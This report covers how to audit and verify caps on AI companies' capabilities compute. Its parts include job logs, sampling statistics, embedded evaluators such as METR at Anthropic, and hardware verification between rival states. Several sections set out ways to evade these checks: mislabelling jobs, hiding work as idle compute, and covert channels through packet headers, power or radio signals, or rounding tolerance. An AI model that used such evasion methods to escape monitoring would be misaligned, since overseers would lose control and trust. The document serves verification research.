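An auditor inside a cooperative company has much more to work with than export officials, who try to track chips without much help from the people who hold them. The company schedules its own jobs and keeps records of them, and a law or contract can oblige it to open those records. Lifland divides the auditor's work into confirming that the visible compute went to the uses the company declared and confirming that the company has no other compute. The search for other compute depends on the chip inventory. The most detailed plan for checking the visible compute is verified compute disclosure, which Larsen and Dean proposed in November 2026. Under this plan, a company regularly reports how it used its compute, and an outside auditor checks the report. Rivals who don't trust the company's records at all would also need technical proof.

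### Logging every job

The company would keep one database covering all its compute. Each job would have an entry listing the type of chip, the time and the number of chip-hours (a chip-hour is one chip running for one hour). The other details would depend on the kind of job.

| Kind of job | Other details in the entry |
|---|---|
| Research and development | Owner, code and datasets, the AI agent that started the job, any jobs and agents it started |
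| Serving customers | Customer's account, model, number of tokens, transcript, whether the output feeds into training |
| Internal inference | Account, model, number of tokens, transcript, whether the output feeds into training, any research jobs it launched |
| Monitoring | Owner, model, number of tokens, transcript, the jobs it monitors |

The links between jobs matter because AI agents now start much of the work. A researcher might give an agent one instruction, and the agent might launch hundreds of small experiments. An auditor looking at one experiment alone might not see its purpose, but could follow the links back to the instruction.

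Auditors can't fully check customer traffic because some customers have zero-data-retention agreements, under which the company keeps no copy of what they send or receive. An auditor can measure how much compute these customers used but can't see what it was for, which makes it harder to catch a company that gets capabilities work done through its customers. A company could also do its own research on a competitor's public model, and that work would appear only in the competitor's log, as ordinary customer traffic.

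### From chip-hours to percentages

The company then converts all its chip-hours to H100-equivalents, which can change the result a lot. Suppose it divides its chip-hours equally between B200s used for research and H100s used to serve customers. If a B200 counts as 2.5 H100s, research takes 2.5 / 3.5, or 71 per cent, of the compute rather than half. The right ratio also depends on the job, since extra memory may help a chip more in serving customers than in training. A company could choose ratios that make its figures look better, so Larsen and Dean would require it to publish the ratios.

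Their example shows a company before any slowdown.

| Use | Share of compute |
|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Customer traffic that the company also trains on | 2% |
| Classifiers that look for misuse | 4% |
| Other research and development, including safety | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

The traffic that the company trains on counts towards capabilities, which brings that share to 66 per cent.

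In this invented example, safety and other non-capabilities work takes 4 of the 68 points that go to research, or about 6 per cent. Anthropic's own estimate for a single week, 13 to 20 July, was that safety work took about 6 per cent of its research compute, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The company would expect its numbers to shift in a coordinated slowdown, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

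Idle compute means spare machines, machines that are down and new racks that aren't yet in use. It's hard to audit because idle chips produce no log entries, so a job omitted from the log looks the same as a machine that was switched off. A company with a million H100-equivalents has 336 million chip-hours in two weeks. Seven per cent of that is equivalent to 70,000 chips running for the full two weeks. At the training speed assumed earlier, they could perform about 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly as much as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. An auditor therefore needs evidence from outside the log, such as electricity use, that the chips reported as idle really were.

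### What goes into the public report

Larsen and Dean suggest publishing a disclosure every two weeks. It would include the percentages, how the company and the auditor arrived at them, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also include descriptions of perhaps 30 projects the company had classed as non-capabilities work, chosen at random with probability proportional to their compute.

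Larsen and Dean would also have the company state that it had not used outside compute for capabilities work or mislabelled such work. Executives would be less comfortable leaving a specific false statement uncorrected than a vague report. Larsen and Dean expect chief executives and boards to order internal checks before signing the statement, especially once the disclosure moves into financial filings, where false statements carry legal penalties.

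### Telling capabilities work from safety work

Larsen and Dean's definition of capabilities work also covers research that improves safety, and they admit that they can't draw its boundary precisely. For example, research on making a model follow instructions more faithfully may reduce the risk that it does something its developers didn't intend, but it also gives customers a better product.

In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) argue that restricting the work their definition covers should slow AI progress substantially, even if companies reframe their projects to escape it, and that reasonable experts should largely agree on how to apply it. Counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work would meet these criteria. Westover and Sheffield want a narrower definition, partly so that companies can use the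 rest of their compute for safety and partly because outside access to models spreads power and information. They would still rather count harmless work as capabilities work than miss real capabilities work, but they ignore jobs that use very little compute.

That bias gives companies a reason to cut safety research first. If half of a company's safety research counts toward a capabilities cap, each hour counted displaces an hour of capabilities work the company would rather do. Whether the bias is worth keeping depends on how much real capabilities work a more lenient rule would leave uncounted, which nobody has measured.

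The auditor's job would be easier under the alternative described earlier, which makes companies publish the code and results of their safety work. The auditor would check whether the results were published rather than judge what a project was for. Competitors, who have the expertise to recognise a capabilities advance, would do much of the remaining checking. But a company reports its compute every two weeks, while a research project may take months to produce anything worth publishing, so the auditor would have to accept a project's safety label provisionally and correct the old figures if no publication followed. Someone would still have to judge work that is too dangerous to publish.

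### Using AI to classify the log

A frontier company's log would be far too long for people to read, so Larsen and Dean would use a mixture of AI and human classification. An AI classifier can distort the totals even if nobody cheats and it is equally accurate on capabilities and safety work. Suppose it mislabels 5 per cent of the example company's compute in each research category. It moves 3.2 points of capabilities work into the safety column (5 per cent of 64) and only 0.2 points the other way (5 per cent of 4). Reported safety work rises from 4 to 7 per cent, and nearly half of it is capabilities work.

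Cheating would make this worse, because the company's staff and agents write the job names, code and descriptions that the classifier reads, and they may learn which wording gets the label they want. The classifier might also be the company's own model, sorting records of work on its successor. An auditor could run a second model from another developer and examine the jobs that the two label differently. If the second model has downloadable weights, it can run on the audited company's machines without the log leaving the company. People would still have to label a random sample of jobs without seeing either model's answer, because both models could mislabel the same jobs.

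### How many jobs an auditor has to check

The auditor can draw jobs at random, giving each a chance of selection in proportion to its chip-hours. As with missing chips, the chance of catching at least one mislabelled job depends on the number of draws, n, and the mislabelled share of chip-hours, m:

1 − (1 − m)^n.

With 2 per cent mislabelled, 30 draws give 1 − 0.98^30, or about 45 per cent, and 150 draws give 95 per cent.

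| Mislabelled share of chip-hours | 30 draws | 150 draws |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 26% | 78% |
| 2% | 45% | 95% |
| 5% | 79% | over 99.9% |

Weighting the sample by job size makes it much more likely to include a large mislabelled job. Suppose a log lists 10,000 jobs totalling 4.8 million chip-hours, and a single training job of 96,000 chip-hours, or 2 per cent of the total, is falsely labelled. An auditor who picked 30 jobs at random, without regard to size, would have a 0.3 per cent chance of including it.

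Larsen and Dean draw their 30 projects only from work the company labels as non-capabilities, which makes the sample more likely to catch mislabelled work. If the example company hid capabilities work worth 2 per cent of all its compute among its 4 per cent of other research, a third of the enlarged category would be mislabelled, and thirty draws from it would almost certainly include some of that work. The same amount hidden in customer traffic, a much larger category, would be a smaller share and so harder to detect.

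Repeated reports also raise the chance of drawing a mislabelled job. If a company keeps 2 per cent of the sampled chip-hours under a false label, five reports over ten weeks, with 30 draws each, have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one mislabelled job. A violation that lasts only two weeks is covered by a single sample of 30 draws.

All these figures assume that the auditor recognises every mislabelled job in the sample. If the auditor spots only half of them, a 2 per cent violation is as hard to find as a 1 per cent violation in the table. After 30 draws with no errors, the auditor can say with 95 per cent confidence only that less than about 10 per cent of the chip-hours are mislabelled. Bringing that bound below 6 per cent takes 49 draws with no errors.

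### The 6 per cent estimate

Larsen and Dean don't think their basic process is strong enough to verify a slowdown, because a real limit would put companies under great pressure to evade it. They identify seven kinds of attack on the process. Broadly, a log can be incomplete, the company can use outside compute, or it can classify capabilities work as something else. The last two can happen without explicit deception, as staff who want to continue their research gradually shift to whatever the rules count least. Employees may also conspire without the knowledge of the company's leaders.

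Larsen and Dean argue that additional audit measures against these attacks could limit the error to about 6 per cent, even under significant pressure. They reached this figure by reasoning about the attacks and the countermeasures, not by running a trial.

The effect of an error of that size depends on the cap. If the error is 6 per cent of the company's total compute, a company with a 15 per cent cap on capabilities work could report 15 per cent while using 21, or 1.4 times its allowance. By Tadepalli's formula for research speed, that much extra compute would make software progress about 16 per cent faster (1.4^0.45 ≈ 1.16), so the cap would still be mostly effective. With a cap of 5 per cent, the same error would let the company use more than twice its allowance and speed up progress by about 43 per cent. If the error is instead 6 per cent of the reported share, a company that reports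 15 per cent is using at most 16, which is a minor problem.

Nobody has yet tested whether auditors can find outside compute, or whether staff under a binding cap would label their work honestly. It would be easiest to test whether experts agree on the labels. A cooperative company could do this now by having two audit teams separately classify the same two weeks of its log and compare their results. If the results differed by more than 6 per cent of the compute, the overall estimate would be very unlikely to be right.

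### Evaluators inside the company

A log contains only what staff or agents wrote about a job, so an auditor who doubts an entry needs to be able to ask the people who ran the job. Evaluators embedded in the company can do that, an idea that comes from model testing. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that outsiders who test only the finished model learn too little, because some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before release, and because much depends on the company's own monitoring and procedures.

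Amodei cites banking as a precedent, since regulators sometimes place supervisors in a bank to work alongside its employees. Today's AI evaluators have similar access, but at the company's invitation, whereas bank supervisors are public officials with a legal right to see the bank's records.

Anthropic's arrangement began publicly on 15 October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people from METR received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. The company is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mentions early talks with others, including Hugging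 Face. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised. Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may disclose that OpenAI declined to attest. Under the same terms, a compute auditor might be unable to publish an engineer's statement that a safety project was really capabilities work.

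These first assessments at OpenAI focus on alignment and safeguards. Anthropic has said that its embedded evaluators will monitor measurements such as compute allocation, so its arrangement comes closer to a compute audit. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends a format that would suit such an audit well. The developer makes a specific claim, the evaluators try to verify or falsify it, and the public gets a report. Here, the claim could be "We used no more than 15 per cent of our compute for capabilities work."

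### What METR learned at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the fullest account of what outsiders can learn from inside a frontier company. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. They did not ask to try the unreleased models.

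METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

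People outside the company had less information. IFP, a US policy institute, notes that Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent speed-up in AI capabilities as of August. METR's results differed partly because it saw scores for unreleased models. METR also had the internal figures needed to rule out faster growth in training compute as the cause of a speed-up.

METR also learned the date when each model became available to most Anthropic employees. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) calls this one of the most useful dates in the assessment, because a model can help build its successor while the public still knows only the previous generation. An auditor checking a waiting period would need the same date.

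Inside access also let METR compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. In its public August risk report, the company said AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. The public wording was arguably accurate, but it left out how close the estimate was to two. Compute disclosures could have the same fault, so a company should have to give its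 estimate and the margin of error, not just say that it was below the cap.

### What the redactions hid

Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of what it had seen but could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Without this evidence, readers can't check the central estimate themselves.

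Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could accelerate other developers. Sam McCandlish, the company's responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details were commercially sensitive. The argument about accelerating others has some force for a slowdown in particular, since publishing a method that speeds up research would speed up every developer's research.

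A compute audit should need fewer redactions. A rival learns little about how to train a better model from knowing that 64 per cent of a company's chips are used for that work. The log is more sensitive because it names datasets, code and experiments, and at 30 project descriptions every two weeks, it would contain 780 a year. Lifland treats publication as desirable but less essential than verification, so an auditor could read the whole log and publish only the totals. Competitors would then have to trust the auditor, much as METR's readers have to trust METR.

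The assessment might also have produced the first outside check of how a frontier company uses its compute. METR had planned to examine how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this part midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. Anthropic's figure of 6 per cent for safety work therefore remains its own estimate. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the company had written in September that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

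### Who chooses and pays the auditor

METR relies on donations and takes no payment from the companies it assesses, but it does accept access and free use of their models (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). For example, OpenAI paid for the $400,000 in tokens that METR used to investigate the company's July incident (Stan, 2026, *California is deciding who may verify AI*). During the Anthropic assessment, one member of METR's team had been in talks with the company about a job and turned down an offer. METR disclosed this conflict of interest and had a colleague without one review that person's work.

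Companies may influence auditors more through access than through money. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR says that in an earlier pilot with several companies, its need for good working relationships led it to set "a relatively high bar" for contesting redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. That restraint may be reasonable in a voluntary pilot, but in a slowdown companies need those comparisons to know whether their rivals are keeping to the same limit.

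Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it. This independence is hard to arrange, even for Anthropic. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluation capacity, which gives Accenture a large commercial interest in the relationship. OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down, according to a press report that Mowshowitz cites.

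A public body could remove some of these pressures by choosing the auditors, collecting the same kind of fee from every company and guaranteeing access by law. Auditors could then contest a redaction without risking their next assignment. The work would also need more people. A team the size of METR's has about 25 person-days in each two-week reporting period, so checking 150 jobs would mean six per person per day, with no time left to look for missing logs or outside compute. Stan reports that California has passed a bill, SB 813, to certify independent verifiers by 2028. That is a year or more after Larsen and Dean's estimated start date for a compute cap, January 2027.

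## Checking compliance between parties that do not trust each other

METR's staff could read Anthropic's internal documents because the company gave them access, and both are subject to the same courts. Rival states can't rely on voluntary access or shared courts. The owner of a data centre controls the machines that produce the evidence, and could falsify the logs, the software or even the chips before an inspector arrives. If inspectors bring their own equipment, a device that reads an AI cluster's traffic could also copy the model's weights, training data or code. Workload verification, which means confirming that chips ran the computation their owner declared and nothing else, therefore has to work between rivals who suspect each other's hardware.

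Taking hardware apart may not reveal sabotage. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a MIRI working paper, describes how researchers sabotaged chips by changing only the distribution of impurities in the silicon. The circuit layout stays the same, and even an electron microscope would probably miss the change. Nuclear arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides of a treaty could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

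Inspectors can deter cheating by checking only a small random sample of the work, because a country that cheats while remaining in an agreement has to avoid detection every time.

### The first proposals

In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check training runs, and later designs build on it. AI chips would occasionally record a hash of the weights they held, and the owner would keep the training data, the code and a series of saved checkpoints. Inspectors would later pick a stretch of the run, start from the checkpoint at its beginning, repeat the training steps and see whether they arrived at the checkpoint at its end. If the owner had lied about the data or the code, repeating the steps would not produce that checkpoint.

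Inspectors need somewhere to repeat the work. Scher and Thiergart expected them to use a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak secrets, and called this "a tall order".

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker and colleagues, describes six layers of verification, each of which could in principle verify compliance on its own. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, taps on the network cables between them, and sensors that measure physical quantities such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence work, which states could start with little preparation. But Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers until much more research is done. Their plan covers only projects that use thousands of chips for months, so it would miss small experiments.

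*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) studies several possible agreements under deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. It proposes a "digital perimeter", a boundary around a cluster where devices record a fingerprint of all traffic that crosses it. MIRI's design uses the same idea.

### Recording everything and rerunning a sample

Cankaya's design separates recording evidence from checking it. Recording is very simple and runs all the time. Checking is complicated, but inspectors check only a random sample of records, and as with counting chips, the sample doesn't have to grow with the size of the data centre.

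1. The two sides seal off a group of AI servers so that all data going in or out has to cross monitored cables.
2. A network tap, a device that copies the traffic on a cable, computes a hash of each small block of data. It sends the inspectors only the hashes.
3. The owner computes the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic, which confirms that the tap sent nothing else. It stores the original data and writes a list of what each block contains.
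4. Later, the inspectors pick some hashes at random. The owner has to feed the matching data into a small joint cluster inside its own building.
5. The cluster checks the data against the hashes, reruns the computation and compares the result with the recorded one. It also checks whether the work was allowed.
6. If all the computers in the cluster agree, the cluster releases a short verdict to both sides.

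The hashes commit the owner to its records because nobody can feasibly construct different data with the same hash. The owner therefore can't alter records undetected after learning which ones the inspectors want. The hashes also reveal nothing useful about the data.

The owner can check the tap because it is a passive splitter, which divides the light in the owner's outgoing fibre between the two sides. The simplest splitter is two glass fibres fused together, which either side can examine under a microscope. The owner's equipment then converts the signal from light to electricity and back before it leaves the building, which removes any message hidden in the light's exact wavelength or timing.

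The joint cluster consists of at least three separate computers, one trusted by the owner, one by the inspectors and one by a third party. They come from different supply chains, receive identical data and compare their answers before releasing anything. No single computer has to be trusted by everyone, but the design fails if they all share the same flaw. To get enough speed, each party can use ordinary AI chips to rerun the owner's computation and a much simpler computer to compare the results. The AI chips never receive the result the owner claimed, so a sabotaged chip can't copy it.

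Nuclear inspectors have used a similar arrangement. A system called CIVET analyses radiation measurements from a warhead and releases only a yes or no, because the full measurements would reveal how the warhead works. An AI cluster needs much more computing power and more complicated software, which leaves more room for attacks.

An owner who can't supply data matching a hash has failed the check. A rerun that gives the wrong answer is more ambiguous, because the cause could be a lie, a software fault or a cosmic ray flipping a bit. The agreement will collapse under false accusations if inspectors treat every mismatch as a breach, but nobody will fear detection if they accept every excuse. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree in advance on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations, but doesn't specify what they should involve. The number of faults also needs a limit, since the inspectors'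 computer could be made to fail deliberately, leaking one bit of information each time through whether it failed.

### What a network tap can miss

A tap at the edge of a cluster can catch hidden work only when the results leave the cluster, because it doesn't observe the chips. The owner must therefore have no other way to get the results out. An owner could also hide them in several parts of the network traffic. For example, each data packet has a header containing some numbers that the sender can choose freely, and these could encode a message. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose passing all traffic through a gateway that replaces these numbers with random ones. The two sides would generate the random numbers together, so that neither could choose them.

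A server could also send signals without the network cable, by radio or by varying its power use, which an accomplice could measure from outside. Cankaya recommends radio jamming and filters on power lines, and expects them to limit hidden signals to less than one kilobit per second, but not to eliminate them. The weights of DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, take up about 1.3 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, so sending them at one kilobit per second would take about 340 years.

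However, a page of text would take less than half a minute to send. This matters more for a slowdown than for a treaty about stolen models, because the valuable result of a secret experiment may be a few numbers showing which training method works better. Inspectors therefore also need evidence that the owner has accounted for every large block of computing time.

The joint cluster needs even tighter protection because the inspectors' own computer handles secret data there. A leak of a few bits could matter, for example if it revealed the answer to a yes-or-no question about the data. The cluster may fit in three server racks, so it is easier to guard than a whole data centre.

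### Why honest reruns give different answers

Computers round numbers after each operation, so the order of additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds back to 1,000, and the same happens with the second 4. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. AI chips add millions of numbers in an order that depends on the chip, the software and how many other requests they are handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a large Qwen model answered the same prompt 1,000 times with its random choices switched off and produced 80 different answers.

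Their test allows for these differences. To choose the next token, a model gives every possible token i a score, ℓ(i). The software adds a random number g(i), multiplied by a setting called temperature, T, and picks the token with the highest total:

z(i) = ℓ(i) + T × g(i).

The random numbers come from a seed, so if the owner has to use an agreed seed, the inspectors can reproduce the numbers and calculate which token they would have picked. The test measures the gap between the totals for the inspectors' token and the owner's token. If the tokens match, the gap is zero. A rounding difference can change the pick when two totals are nearly equal, which leaves a small gap, but a different model or setting produces larger or more frequent gaps. The inspectors average the gaps over many tokens and compare the result with averages from honest runs.

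In the experiments, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly. Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether they could recognise a model that the owner had compressed to 4-bit numbers, which would free some of the owner's chips for other work. With 300 tokens, the test scored above 0.999 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect all four kinds of deviation in the main comparison. A slight change in temperature was harder to detect in a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model when the honest runs came from two types of chip, because honest results then varied more. The test therefore becomes weaker as an agreement accepts more kinds of hardware.

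The main comparison allowed a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. At that rate, 3,000 checks of an honest owner would produce about 30 alarms, so an alarm should lead to a longer test before anyone makes an accusation. Longer tests are practical because a model can process a finished answer three to five times as fast as it can write one. Checking 1 per cent of all answers this way would take roughly 0.2 to 0.3 per cent of the computing power used to produce them all.

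Tolerance for rounding differences could let a cheat hide data in a model's output. If an owner could choose between two tokens at 2 per cent of positions undetected, a million tokens could carry 20,000 hidden bits. Cankaya proposes to prevent this by reproducing the rounding exactly. The owner would record the chip type, the software, how the model was divided among chips, and how many requests the chips processed together. Software could then imitate the original order of additions, even on other hardware. Cankaya has demonstrated this with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, using a program not yet designed for speed.

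### Rerunning part of a training run

Training is harder to check than inference because so many chips work on a single computation. If a run uses 100,000 chips and each training step takes 10 seconds, one step uses 278 chip-hours. A rack of 72 similar chips in the joint cluster would need nearly four hours to repeat that step, if the rack worked as efficiently. Repeating ten minutes of the run would take almost ten days. Inspectors would therefore have to check isolated steps, and the owner would have to save enough data to reconstruct the model's state at whichever steps the inspectors chose.

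The perimeter also has to be larger for training. For inference, Cankaya would draw it around a few hundred chips, which can hold a complete model. A training run might need one perimeter around the entire cluster, or taps on the much faster cables inside it.

A successful rerun shows that the declared step leads to the declared result, but not that the declared data was harmless or that the owner did no other training. Baker and colleagues list detecting code and data designed to pass a partial rerun as an open problem. They also propose comparing the computing time used by declared work with the total the chips could have delivered, as estimated from power meters and other sensors. Without that comparison, an owner could declare a real but small run and claim that its chips had done nothing else.

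### Limits on network bandwidth

A simpler method limits the bandwidth between groups of chips, which makes large training runs impractical without examining any of the work. Training requires heavy traffic between these groups, while separate copies of a model exchange very little during inference. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate the bandwidth each would need for a model the size of DeepSeek-R1. If each training step takes 10 seconds, a group of chips sends 1.34 terabytes and receives the same amount per step, or about 270 gigabytes a second in total. A group of 72 chips that serves 10,000 tokens per second per chip, at two bytes per token, needs about 1.4 megabytes a second. Training therefore needs on the order of 100,000 times as much bandwidth.

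Sarbakysh and Moskvin measured the traffic between two machines with two Nvidia A100 chips each. Training generated about 2 to 3 gigabytes a second. Text inference averaged about 10 kilobytes a second, and image generation peaked at around 700 kilobytes a second. A limit of one megabyte a second would have allowed all the inference and made the training runs impractically slow. Loading a model onto the chips exceeded the limit, so an agreement would need an exception for loading, supervised by inspectors.

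Sarbakysh and Moskvin also tried DiLoCo, a distributed training method, with the two machines combining their results only every 500 steps. This cut the data sent between the machines from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. At one megabyte a second, the transfer would take 28 hours instead of nearly four months. They conclude that the limit withstands basic attempts to evade it.

The limit would slow a larger model much more. With a model the size of DeepSeek-R1, the chips would compute for 83 minutes and then wait more than two weeks for one exchange. But if a new method reduced the data exchanged a hundredfold, the wait would be less than four hours, and the chips could compute more than a quarter of the time. Bandwidth limits therefore depend on slow progress in low-communication training, which several groups already research for legitimate reasons.

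Each isolated group of chips can also train a model by itself. Scher and Thiergart give 128 chips as an example of a group with fast internal connections. At the training speed assumed earlier, 128 H100s would pass 10^24 FLOP in about seven and a half months. Bandwidth limits alone therefore can't enforce MIRI's proposed ban, though they would block runs at 10^27 FLOP.

Reinforcement learning is another weak point of bandwidth limits. The experiments didn't cover it, and much of its computing time goes into generating attempts at tasks, which produces network traffic that looks like inference. The limits would also allow internal inference that helps researchers build the next model. They are better suited to enforcing a rule against large pretraining runs than a cap on all capabilities compute.

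Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* adds a router that sends each inference request to a randomly chosen group of chips. This makes it harder to train a model by passing work along a fixed chain of groups. The design requires no reruns, so inspectors need no access to the content of the traffic.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical certificate that a computation gave a certain result. Anyone can check the proof without learning the computation's secret inputs. The owner could prove, without revealing a registered model's weights, that the model produced a given answer. Inspectors would no longer need the joint cluster, because their equipment would not have to process the owner's secrets.

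Producing the proofs is slow. The zkLLM system took 803 seconds on one A100 to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens, a pass that normally takes a tiny fraction of that time. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate of 18 days for a 2,000-token answer, which assumes one such proof per token, and they consider the method impractical for now.

Cankaya is more optimistic, because inspectors need proofs for only a small sample, and one proof could cover a whole answer. In Cankaya's calculation, a company with 200,000 AI chips serves 17 billion requests a day and sets aside 100 chips, which produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all the proofs are valid, inspectors can be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.028 per cent of requests broke the rules.

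If the owner needed a separate proof for each token, the same 100 chips could cover only about five answers of 2,000 tokens a day, and five clean answers would not rule out that 45 per cent of the work was illicit. Assuming one proof per answer is reasonable for checks after the fact, because a model can process all the tokens of a finished text in one pass. But today's proofs use whole numbers, while AI chips use rounded fractions, so a proof may not match the original output exactly. Nobody has yet built a zero-knowledge proof that reproduces a chip's rounding exactly.

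Proofs also take longer for larger models. If proving time keeps growing with the square root of model size, as it did in the zkLLM tests, a model 100 times larger would take ten times as long per proof. The standard systems hide the weights but reveal the model's architecture, which frontier labs also keep secret. A proof covers only the work the owner chooses to present, so inspectors would still need taps or meters to find the rest.

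### Memory wipes, power meters and guards

One way to limit hidden work is to erase everything a server holds. Inspectors give the server a starting number, which it must use to compute enough data to fill its memory. They then ask for the contents of random memory locations. A server that had kept a secret model in memory would lack some of the data and would have to recompute it before answering.

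samdorey, in *Memory Wipes*, describes tests by Amodo Design, a British hardware engineering firm. The inspectors allow about one millisecond for an answer. The tested processor could compute 40.9 million hashes a second, or 40,900 in a millisecond. Amodo arranged the data so that recomputing a missing piece takes at least 65,536 hashes, too many to finish in time.

An early version of the program erased more than 1,900 of the 2,000 megabytes of memory in a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, along with an attached disk. Amodo also measured the speed on a server with H200 chips, and from those results it estimates that wiping one tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system would take 43 minutes, not counting its disks. With 15 terabytes of disk storage, the wipe could take more than a day, because the test disk slowed to a small fraction of its advertised speed once its fast cache was full.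 Done weekly, a 43-minute wipe would take up 0.4 per cent of a server's time, and a 24-hour wipe 14 per cent. The wipe also has to cover all connected machines at once, or the owner could move the secret data between them.

Power readings require less equipment. In the example from the previous section, a company reported the equivalent of 70,000 H100s as idle. At full power those chips would draw 49 megawatts, which a meter would easily detect. It is harder to tell from power use what kind of work chips are doing, especially if the owner is trying to disguise it. Scher and Thiergart suggest giving inspectors temporary access to the code so they can record the power pattern of each kind of declared work. Cankaya reports a demonstration in which an AI inspector used power, temperature and similar readings to distinguish training from inference.

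Inspectors and cameras can enforce rules about the building itself by confirming that nobody has connected an extra cable, carried out a disk or opened a tap. Even the MIRI design relies on continuous monitoring of who enters and what they touch, because no seal or enclosure would reliably stop a state with free access to the equipment. This monitoring reduces the owner's secrecy, since a person in the building may learn more than a device that reports only hashes would reveal.

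### What engineers have built

| Method | Demonstrated | Designed but not tested as a system | Conjectured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network taps | Commercial taps in finance and telecoms | A gateway that neither side has to trust | Affordable tapping of the fastest internal cables |
| Rerunning inference | Statistical test on open models; exact replay of one small model | A joint cluster with three independent computers | Reliable results for a frontier model against a hostile state |
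| Bandwidth limits | Test on four A100s | Random routing between groups of chips | Resistance to better low-communication training |
| Memory wipes | Tests on a Raspberry Pi and H200 hardware | Simultaneous wipes across a cluster | Fast wipes that include large disks |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Proofs for a 13-billion-parameter model | Daily sampling of a large company's requests | Proofs that reproduce a chip's rounding |

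The most advanced attempt to combine these parts is a pilot by Amodo Design that joins network taps to the DiFR test on one rack of H200s. The firm described it in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, published after the July 2026 statement by lab employees. Amodo was still building the pilot and did not report error rates or how much it slows computation. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that Amodo has also prototyped bandwidth limits for individual server trays, and that another group, Ulyssean, built a physical tap in 2025.

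Lucid Computing runs a separate test site with racks of H100 servers. A government-funded team controls the test plan, tries to defeat the equipment and publishes the results even when they are unfavourable. Those results should be more informative about hostile owners than tests in which the designers both attack and defend the equipment themselves.

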